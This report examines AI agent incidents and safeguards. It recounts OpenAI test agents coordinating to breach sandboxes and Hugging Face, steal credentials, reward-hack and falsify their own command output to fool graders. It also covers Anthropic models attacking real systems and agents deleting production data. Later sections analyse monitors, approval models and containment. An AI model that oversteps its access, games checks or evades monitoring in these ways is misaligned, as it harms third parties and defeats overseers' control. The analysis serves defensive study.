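An agent's work normally stops when it has used up its budget. The board let other agents continue that work. On 9 July, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder and much more budget left, and the founder sent it a file of notes and findings. The new agent went on to organise hundreds of agents, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

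The behaviour could continue even without a handover. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI also found drift in old records from a training run that contributed to the internal model. Agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. In some of these episodes the agent succeeded at its task and received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely to recur.

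### Credentials shared by 1,200 agents

The first excess permission came from a credential that OpenAI gave to many sandboxes so that agents could install software. The same credential also let the agents leave messages for one another. OpenAI removed it from new work on 5 and 6 July, but the agents then found a way to post messages without a credential.

The agents found the Hugging Face tokens without anyone deciding to grant them, as the PocketOS agent had found its token. The PocketOS agent could use only the credentials in files it could open itself, whereas any agent on the board at OpenAI could use whatever any other agent had found. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a Hugging Face dataset.

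Each credential also gave access to others. The users' tokens, combined with flaws in Hugging Face's software, gave access to credentials for its servers, and those gave access to its internal network and private code. Narrower permissions on any of these credentials would have reduced the damage, but no organisation controlled them all. OpenAI issued the first, Hugging Face's users exposed the next ones, and Hugging Face stored the rest.

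### A false belief about the grader

The cascade began with the mistaken belief that the grader would read transcripts. The founder passed this on to the successor as a fact in its notes, and hundreds of agents then worked on projects that assumed it was true. Agents in the AI Village had also pursued something that didn't exist, a mailing list that o3 had made up. This belief, however, came from a real paper about the real test, so a label showing its source would have made it look more reliable.

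The agents did correct other mistakes. When their sandboxes kept restarting, some suggested that a memory shortage was the cause, but the group dropped the idea after others reported restarts without one. They couldn't test their belief about the grader this way, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to send back information about the grading process, and one learned part of the command that started it. That wasn't enough to show that the transcript check was missing.

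True information did even more damage than the false belief. Working credentials and techniques spread on the board just as quickly, and one agent's success brought in hundreds of others. A filter that blocks false claims between agents, like the one Xie and colleagues built, would have let through a working stolen password.

### Disclosure and response, 16–25 July

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but couldn't identify the model behind them, and said it had reported the case to law enforcement. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then used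 an open model on its own machines.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the package service. The activity was part of a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Responders did not begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, and in the intervening five and a half hours agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store and took control of a server in a research cluster.

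On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, which connected the two investigations. That day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut the research sandboxes off from the package service, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

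By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family and locked away the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### Three explanations

OpenAI's account starts with the models. Reward hacking, the form that specification gaming takes in training and testing, means earning a reward in a way that a task's designers didn't intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board, perhaps partly because they had more time to find it.

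The models had learned similar tricks in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. The instructions for ExploitGym told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents treated this rule mainly as a fact about the grader and looked for ways around it.

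A second explanation is weak isolation. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that did. The agents used that service to exchange messages, store files and get out of the sandboxes, so it was a single point of failure for controls that were supposed to back each other up. Still, OpenAI closed the known routes on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found new ones within two days. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

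The third is poor incident response, and OpenAI concedes that early signals should have led to action sooner. It already had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the test favours the current monitors. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI's new rule is that responders should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would probably have made more difference that day than better monitoring.

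To measure how much its missing safeguards mattered, OpenAI also built an evaluation of how often models taking ExploitGym attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, its production harness and system message could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold compared with the lighter instructions it gives research models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for good reason, since a filter that blocks hacking would make a hacking test pointless. But instructions to stay within bounds wouldn't stop an agent from using the intended flaw, so OpenAI could presumably have kept those.

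The figure supports the view that the same models behave very differently in a different set-up. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells the production version, and it doesn't give the starting rate. A hundredth of the 700 attacking agents would still be seven, and one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds. With so few agents willing to break the rules, though, a group might never have formed on the message board.

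The most immediate failure seems to have been the response. Stopping the run on 27 June and finding out what the agents were doing before starting another would probably have prevented this breach. But it wouldn't have removed the tendency, which had already appeared in May in training tasks unrelated to hacking. Without a change in training, similar behaviour was likely to appear elsewhere.

### Whether the attack was unintentional

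OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked, but the agents acted deliberately. They divided up the work, set deadlines and assigned coordinators. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent explained its decision to continue by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

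No agent told a person what was happening, and agents considered doing so in only three to six transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents tampered with the recorded output of their own commands in small experiments on how to fool the grader.

This comes close to scheming, which would require the agents to have a hidden aim of their own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), written a month before the full reports, described models that stayed focused on their assigned evaluations and had no independent goals. Later evidence complicates that description, because some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, which no task required. Even so, the group aimed to pass ExploitGym, and the agents hid their conduct mostly from automated checks. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning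 about how to deceive people, although they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for it.

The agents' motives made no difference to Hugging Face, which faced an intruder that looked for weak points and adapted when blocked, as an attacker would. That weakens the case for treating accidents separately from attacks. It still matters that no person intended the harm, because there was nobody to deter or prosecute. Only OpenAI, which ran the agents, could have stopped them at the source.

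### Government websites and other tests

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models. It announced a second pause in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that software developers use to retrieve government data, but gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents took freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

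The evaluator Transluce added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found similar incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left them with access. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This explanation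 fits Claude Opus 4.7 least well, because it continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. A newer research model stopped when it realised this. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

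## How these failures are detected

The two organisations that failed to notice Anthropic's models could have looked for an intruder, but a company's own agent is harder to notice when it errs. It logs in with valid credentials and does the sort of work the company set it up to do.

Intrusion detection tools mostly look for known signs of an attack, such as malware, or unusual activity, such as a login from a new country. Kiro's deletion of the Cost Explorer environment probably produced neither, since the command came from an engineer's role and engineers sometimes rebuild environments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe the same problem with a hijacked procurement agent, whose legitimate-looking audit logs delay detection. An accident leaves even less evidence because it involves no break-in.

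Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its models took too much initiative. In one, a model deleted git branches after misreading an instruction. In others, a model uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Engineers routinely delete branches and run migrations. These actions were wrong because the user hadn't wanted them, which a tool that checks only the command can't detect. Detecting an accident therefore usually means comparing what the agent did with what someone asked it to do.

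### Identities and logs

A company can give every running copy of an agent its own account, linked to the person it acts for. The log of the Cost Explorer outage would then have shown a Kiro session as well as the engineer. Separate accounts help most with permission accumulation, because a reviewer can compare what each agent is allowed to do with what it has done. They reveal little about drift, because a drifting agent still uses its own account. In a cascade, they can even point to the wrong agent, because the log records a deletion under the agent that carried it out, not the one that mistakenly requested it.

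Reid and colleagues distinguish which agent caused an outcome from who authorised it. Identities are mostly useful for establishing who authorised it. Finding which agent caused it requires a log of the whole chain that records, for every step, which agent acted, the full text it received, what it produced, which tools it called and what they returned.

An agent's inputs, meaning the text it received, seem to be the most important part of a log, although they take up a lot of space. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could search the logs of 220 failed runs and find the step that made failure inevitable. The best method that only read the logs found this step in 30% of cases when the logs were complete, 19% when they lacked the inputs, and 17% when they also lacked details such as the agents' configuration. In Yue's case, only the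 inputs could have shown whether the agent still had her instruction.

Somebody also has to read the logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In none of them did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list. Some agents that OpenAI tested in July tampered with the recorded output of their own commands, so logs should be stored where agents can't alter them.

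### Comparison with past behaviour

The obvious way to detect drift is to have a monitor learn what normal work looks like and flag departures from it. Rath's drift index is one version of this. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested another on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They looked for silent failures, in which an agent leaves the job undone but doesn't crash and ends with a fluent reply.

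One monitor reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The monitor calculates the average activations just before an action in successful runs, and how much they vary. It then scores each step of a new run by its distance from that average, and gives the whole run the score of its highest-scoring step. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring runs by transcript length alone gave 64%, and scoring them by how similar their wording was to that of successful runs gave 55%.

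The monitor's figure fell to 62% in runs where no tool had returned an error. The main test also used a small Llama model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs. Customers of a closed model normally can't see its activations. The baseline no longer applies when the agent changes, so the monitor can't be used just after an upgrade, when its operator may need it most. Baselines are also poor at revealing old permission accumulation, because an agent that has used excessive access every day for a year looks normal.

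*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) monitors whole groups of agents, because each agent in a cascade can look harmless by itself. At every turn, it estimates how well one agent's activity predicts another's, through messages, shared memory, tools and actions. It goes on alert when this influence grows and its separate patterns start to merge, then checks whether the influence persists or spreads through several channels. It detected cascades better than tools that judge each message separately, but the tests used attacks. The AI Village's search for its mailing list would presumably have produced strong and lasting influence too, but so might a team making steady progress on a hard project.

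### Repeated tests after a change

An operator can keep a set of tasks with known correct outcomes and rerun them whenever somebody changes the model, the system message or the tools. This can reveal drift that the change caused, if the tests resemble the real work. Short tests wouldn't have revealed the danger in Yue's case, because in Wang and colleagues' re-creation the agent deleted emails only after compaction.

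Detecting rare failures takes many tests. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. If an agent does pass all 100, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean 15 failures a day if it does the task 500 times daily.

The agencies add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Test environments also seldom contain the stray credentials found in real environments, so an evaluation would probably not have revealed the danger at PocketOS.

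### Checks on intermediate outputs

A check at each handoff can catch an initial error before other agents build on it. The filter by Xie and colleagues did this with planted claims. A simple program can do some of these checks, such as confirming that a file exists or that a column of numbers adds up. In a smaller set of runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that noting whether a tool had returned an error separated failed runs from successful ones 68% of the time.

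A check finds only the faults it tests for. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) describes agents that planned a trip and recorded a nightly room price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities, but the wrong room price stayed in the final plan. Passing a review may have made that plan look more trustworthy. Checking each output separately also misses faults that appear only when the outputs are combined.

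### Review by a second model

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code sends the agent's tool calls to a second model for approval. This model can compare a call with the user's request, so it is well suited to catching a single action that goes too far, such as using a credential that nobody meant the agent to have. According to Anthropic's figures, as relayed by the blog gu-log (2026), auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 9 of 52 real overeager actions (17%). Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

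BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a separate stress test, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). The testers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which makes these cases harder than most real work. Anthropic's 52 examples are probably easier than average, because somebody must have noticed each of them. The miss rate in ordinary use may well lie between the rates for these two sets of cases.

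Naagarajan and Streif used an open model from Mistral to judge whether each completed customer-service run had failed. The model classified 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing failures from successes. Success depended on the final state of the database, and a failed conversation could end with the same polite words as a successful one. A stronger model might do better, but any reviewer needs to see the outcome as well as the transcript. A reviewer can also miss the same problems as the agent, and may approve a series of actions that are each reasonable but together cause a cascading failure.

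### A thousand alerts for nine accidents

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its alerts will be real. Checking every alert at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, or about ten full-time staff. They will also get used to finding nothing, much like the testers who stopped reading permission prompts.

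The detector isn't a bad one. Its false alarms outnumber its successes because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one. In general, if a share p of actions is harmful, and the detector catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of alerts that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Failed runs are much more common than harmful actions, but most alerts about them can still be false. When Naagarajan and Streif allowed their monitor to flag 10% of successful runs, a quarter of its alerts were correct if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% were correct if 1% failed. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace human review.

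Ranking by severity helps because most actions can't do much damage. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions delete data, change permissions or send information outside the company, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. The company could check alerts on those actions immediately and only sample the other alerts. If it also narrowed its agents' permissions, they might complete only 2,000 such actions, including 2 harmful ones.

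| Alerts that people check immediately | Actions covered | Harmful actions among them | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Severe actions only | 20,000 | 8 | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
| Severe actions only, after narrowing permissions | 2,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |

Ranking alone doesn't prevent any harm, and it leaves the two less severe accidents to chance. It also depends on knowing what an action affects. Nothing in the PocketOS request marked the volume as production, so a ranking would have had to treat every volume deletion as severe. Limits on actions, however, prevent six of the eight severe accidents in this example. A refused request is also useful evidence that an agent tried to act outside its role.

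An alert may still come too late to prevent the damage. At PocketOS, a detector that didn't pause the request could only have alerted Crane sooner to what had happened.

### Finding the agent and the step

After a failure, an investigator usually starts from the damage and works backwards, checking at each step whether the agent introduced the error or received it from elsewhere. When a step looks suspicious, the investigator can correct it and rerun the system from there to see whether the failure disappears. This needs several reruns because a model may act differently each time.

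Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tried to use language models to identify which agent and step caused a failure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected 184 failed runs in a benchmark called Who&When, and experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The models read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving it to locate the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

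Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82% of the long logs and the right step in 36%. On short logs, it found the agent in 67% and the step in 51%. The percentages imply that the study used only 28 long logs. The study also found that small models seem to hold more information than their answers show. Qwen 7B named the right step in about 13% of short logs, while a simple classifier that read its activations found it in 48%. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled failures, but the result suggests that better ways of questioning a model could help.

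Real agent runs can be far longer. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs, with a median length of 145 steps, in which nobody induced the failure. With one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the exact step that caused the failure in 3% to 13% of cases. A new method raised this to 24% by retrieving suspicious steps and then checking whether the instructions that led to them already contained the error. It found the responsible role in 51% of cases, though always naming the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40%. Human annotators also found the task hard, and two of them labelling the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time.

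In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps slightly, from 30% to 33%. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for customer-service agents, recommends reruns that change the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. That would suit a case like Yue's, where compaction and a leftover instruction are both plausible causes. If the reruns don't isolate a cause, the system records the case as having several causes or an unknown one.

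### When no single step was decisive

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a decisive step. *LongRCA Bench* defines it as the earliest serious error that nobody repaired. Chen and colleagues assign it to a later reviewer if catching that error was the reviewer's job, because the run could still have succeeded until then. People using different definitions can therefore correctly blame different agents for the same failure.

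Experts often disagree about which steps caused an agent failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16% were marked by all three experts, and 56% were marked by just one. In and colleagues argue that this reflects different but reasonable views of how the agents should have done the job. They suggest ranking steps by how many reviewers mark them, which gives engineers a useful order for repairs.

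Other failures may have no single step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found such a step in only 66. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Their labels for those cases mark where it stopped, usually near the end. As a result, a rule that always named the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on several sets of runs. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find causes.

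*AUDITA* (2026) studies agents that solve mathematical problems and pass their answers to another agent responsible for checking them. It argues that blaming only the solver misses a joint cause in almost every failure, because the checker could have prevented it. Its scoring counts a neglected duty as a cause, so methods that name one culprit were bound to score badly. Still, the argument fits PocketOS well. The data would have survived if the token had had narrower permissions, if the agent had checked its guess, or if Railway had delayed the deletion, and choosing one of these as the cause mostly determines who has to change something.

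According to Reid and colleagues, better records can help when a log is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to identify, but not when harm arises from many actions that were each reasonable. In those cases, only the whole group of agents can count as the cause. Artificial benchmarks tend to leave such cases out. For example, each of the 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro* was made by inserting a fault into a run that had been going well.

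### What incident counts can show

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security vendor Cyera, draws on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online forums. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted them, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage by AI systems in companies, 188 of them without an outside attacker.

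The collection is good evidence that such accidents happen in real companies and take many forms, from deleted files to runaway bills. Its totals are less reliable. The published categories add up to 218 cases, and the article doesn't explain how they relate to the 188. Three cases listed as separate each involved a bill of $47,000, so they may be versions of one story. The article also describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Railway recovered it. It includes a leak of customer records at Sears Home Services that seems to have come from a publicly accessible database rather than an agent's actions.

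Selection bias is a bigger problem than these errors. A case enters the collection only if somebody notices it, makes it public and describes it well enough for the researchers to find. Deletions by coding agents, which make up 65 of the cases, easily meet these conditions because the damage is obvious and developers often report faults on public websites. A password that an agent copied into the wrong file may go unnoticed for years. Halamish and Tokarev expect that companies greatly under-report leaks and excess permissions. Cyera has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but some people without one have a similar impression. The programmer Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people across companies and industries about agents that delete production data or act after being told not to.

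The trend is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but journalists and users were also paying more attention. Without knowing how much work agents did in each period, nobody can tell from these figures whether a given agent became more or less likely to cause harm.

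The AI Incident Database is also limited to what becomes public. It is more useful for comparing accounts of a single event, such as the Cost Explorer outage. Counting entries in automated trackers can also mix experiments with accidents. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026), for example, is an incident monitor entry that describes a research finding about agents that operate desktop computers.

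A company that discloses its agents' failures can also look worse than one that publishes nothing. Of the 44 cases on METR's list, 21 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes about its new models. Estimating how often agents cause harm requires searching a complete set of records, including the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic did this for its own test runs, but those figures don't apply to agents doing ordinary work.

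## How these failures are contained

Containment limits the damage from a mistake even when an alert would come too late, as it would have at PocketOS. Some controls restrict what an agent can do, some interrupt it while it works, and others make the damage reversible.

### Permissions for a single task

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that least privilege can apply at several levels. Suppose a clinic's agent sends appointment reminders. The clinic can decide which tools the agent has, at which step it may use each one, whom it may write to, how much of a patient's record it receives, and what access it may pass to a sub-agent. If the clinic restricts only the list of tools, the agent's email tool can still send messages to anyone.

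Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much limiting permissions by task adds to limiting them by department. The test used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, weighted from 1 to 3 by how dangerous they are. Restricting each agent to the permissions its department might ever need removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Having a small language model also read each task and predict which permissions it required raised this to 84.4%.

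But the small model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for real use should wrongly withhold permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met that standard. The 84.4% figure is also inflated because it includes permissions that the model was wrong to remove, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

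Withholding necessary access can lead to accidents. The PocketOS agent started looking for a token after a credential problem blocked its work, so an agent that is refused access needs an easy way to request it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of permissions may omit access the task needs while including unrelated sensitive access.

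A less rigid approach is to allow dangerous actions only when a task requires and authorises them. *SkillScope* tested this on 95 add-on skills with excess privileges, and the number of task sequences that triggered excessive actions fell from 249 to 27. It did not delete those actions from the skills altogether because doing so substantially harmed legitimate work.

### Credentials that expire and permissions that shrink

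The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. If the PocketOS token had expired once Crane finished setting up his web addresses, it would not have worked when the agent found it. An expiring credential doesn't prevent mistakes during the job, though.

When one agent delegates to another, the permissions should get narrower. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, enforce this with a simple rule:

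sub-agent's permissions ⊆ administrator's list for the sub-agent ∩ supervisor's permissions

A sub-agent can use only the permissions it shares with the agent that called it. If a read-only reporting agent sends a maintenance agent a request to delete orders, the deletion fails because the reporting agent doesn't have permission to delete. This prevents the confused deputy problem even if neither agent detects it.

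Reid and colleagues also recommend rechecking authorisation at every privileged step, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. Withdrawing a permission during a long task should interrupt the agents using it. However, rechecking doesn't stop a harmful action that the rule allows. Kiro's deletion at Amazon would presumably have passed every check based only on whether the engineer's role allowed it.

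### Enforced limits and written rules

Other controls, such as sandboxes, limit the damage while an agent works. If an agent deletes everything in a sandbox, it destroys only a copy, provided the sandbox has no route to the original. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandbox through a service they needed to install software.

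Many teams rely on a file of written rules to keep agents within bounds. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a program that sits in front of a service and blocks forbidden requests. Three coding agents worked on tasks that tempted them to overstep, for example by using an administrator's route that destroyed data. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, and the gate blocked every attempt. Two of the attempts came from an agent that had the rules file. Without the gate, and with a neutral file in place of the rules, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

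These numbers are small, and some of the attempts followed instructions that Dhuri had planted, so they were closer to attacks than to accidents. An error in the run script also meant that agents with the rules file almost always worked behind the gate, so the study can't show how well the file works alone. The file may have some effect, though. In all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found, while in five runs with it, the agent tried something similar once and the gate stopped it.

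The rules file also lowered the pass rate of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, mainly because the agent followed a rule that conflicted with the task requirements.

Rate and spending limits restrict how much an agent can do in a given time. If Yue's email system had allowed her agent only 20 deletions an hour, she would have lost 20 emails rather than hundreds by the time she reached her computer. Reid and colleagues suggest similar limits on sub-agents, requests and computing resources, which would also restrict how much an endless loop could consume. However, these limits also hinder legitimate bulk work, and they don't stop a single request from deleting a whole database.

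### Approval by a person

The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

Human approval works only if reviewers have time to consider each request. If a careful decision takes five minutes, one reviewer can make at most 96 in an eight-hour day. Reid and colleagues advise companies to set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest adding known bad requests to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment failed a test of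 this kind.

Approval requests could also be more informative. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out how to reverse an action and shows the steps to the reviewer before they approve it. If the system lists no steps, the reviewer knows that the request deserves careful review.

### Approval by a model

Anthropic describes how Claude Code's auto mode handles an action:

1. Actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
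2. For almost everything else, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as permission to run anything through Python, which covers some of the permissions users have accumulated by clicking "don't ask again". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to a person.

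Anthropic's published error rates show what the second look changes:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting wrong refusals from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also causes the system to miss more than twice as many harmful ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

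Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the commands from the tester experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that auto mode had allowed. These commands were clearly dangerous, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about ambiguous consent.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions manually may do different work.

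The outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions also reveals a weakness in the first step. BestHub's separate figures for actions that reached the model imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never did, so improving the model wouldn't catch them. Most of these were presumably file operations inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how its testers performed, that advice makes sense only if the reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

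### Delayed deletion, backups and rollback

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world, which may be only partly reversible. For example, an agent can move a file back to its old folder, but it can't take back an email that someone has already read.

Delayed deletion makes one of the most damaging actions reversible for a while. The system hides the data at once but erases it only after a set period, such as the 48 hours on Railway's website. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting data, including the one that the PocketOS agent used. During the delay, the company keeps paying for storage and holds personal data for longer than its customers may expect.

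Backups help when the delay has expired or something has corrupted the data without deleting it. The credential that can delete the original must not be able to delete the backup. A company loses the work done since its latest backup, which can be up to a day's work if it backs up every night. Someone also has to practise restoring the backup, since the broadcaster TV4 discovered that its backup system had failed only when it needed it.

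Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, which for an agent should include both its files and its context. If only the files go back, the agent's context still shows steps as complete even though their results are gone. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the two together and keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something different.

When a system can't return to an earlier state, it may be able to take a compensating action instead. *POLAR* describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that prepares one for each step in advance and, after a failure, carries them out in reverse order. An agent that had booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel, then the flight. Unlike a true reversal, this can leave a loss, such as a cancellation fee.

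### Revoking credentials and stopping agents

After an accident, revoking credentials is usually more urgent than stopping the agent, because revocation also disables agents that nobody knows about. It has to cover every credential the agent created, found or passed on. Even that may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents found a way to post messages without a credential.

Stopping an agent should also stop its sub-agents. Reid and colleagues call this recursive shutdown, in which the supervisor passes the stop signal to every agent it started. They also recommend giving each agent a time limit after which it shuts itself down, in case the signal fails to arrive. The stop command should work outside the agent's conversation, because Yue's agent carried on despite her messages there.

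Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause damage. For example, an agent stopped halfway through changing a database's structure may leave the database unusable by both the old and new versions of the software. This is one reason to back up the data before a risky job.

### Structured handoffs

A company can also limit how errors spread between agents by using structured handoffs, in which one agent must complete a form with fixed fields before another accepts the work. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney the following week, with two nights in a hotel near a conference. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, but a second agent makes the booking.

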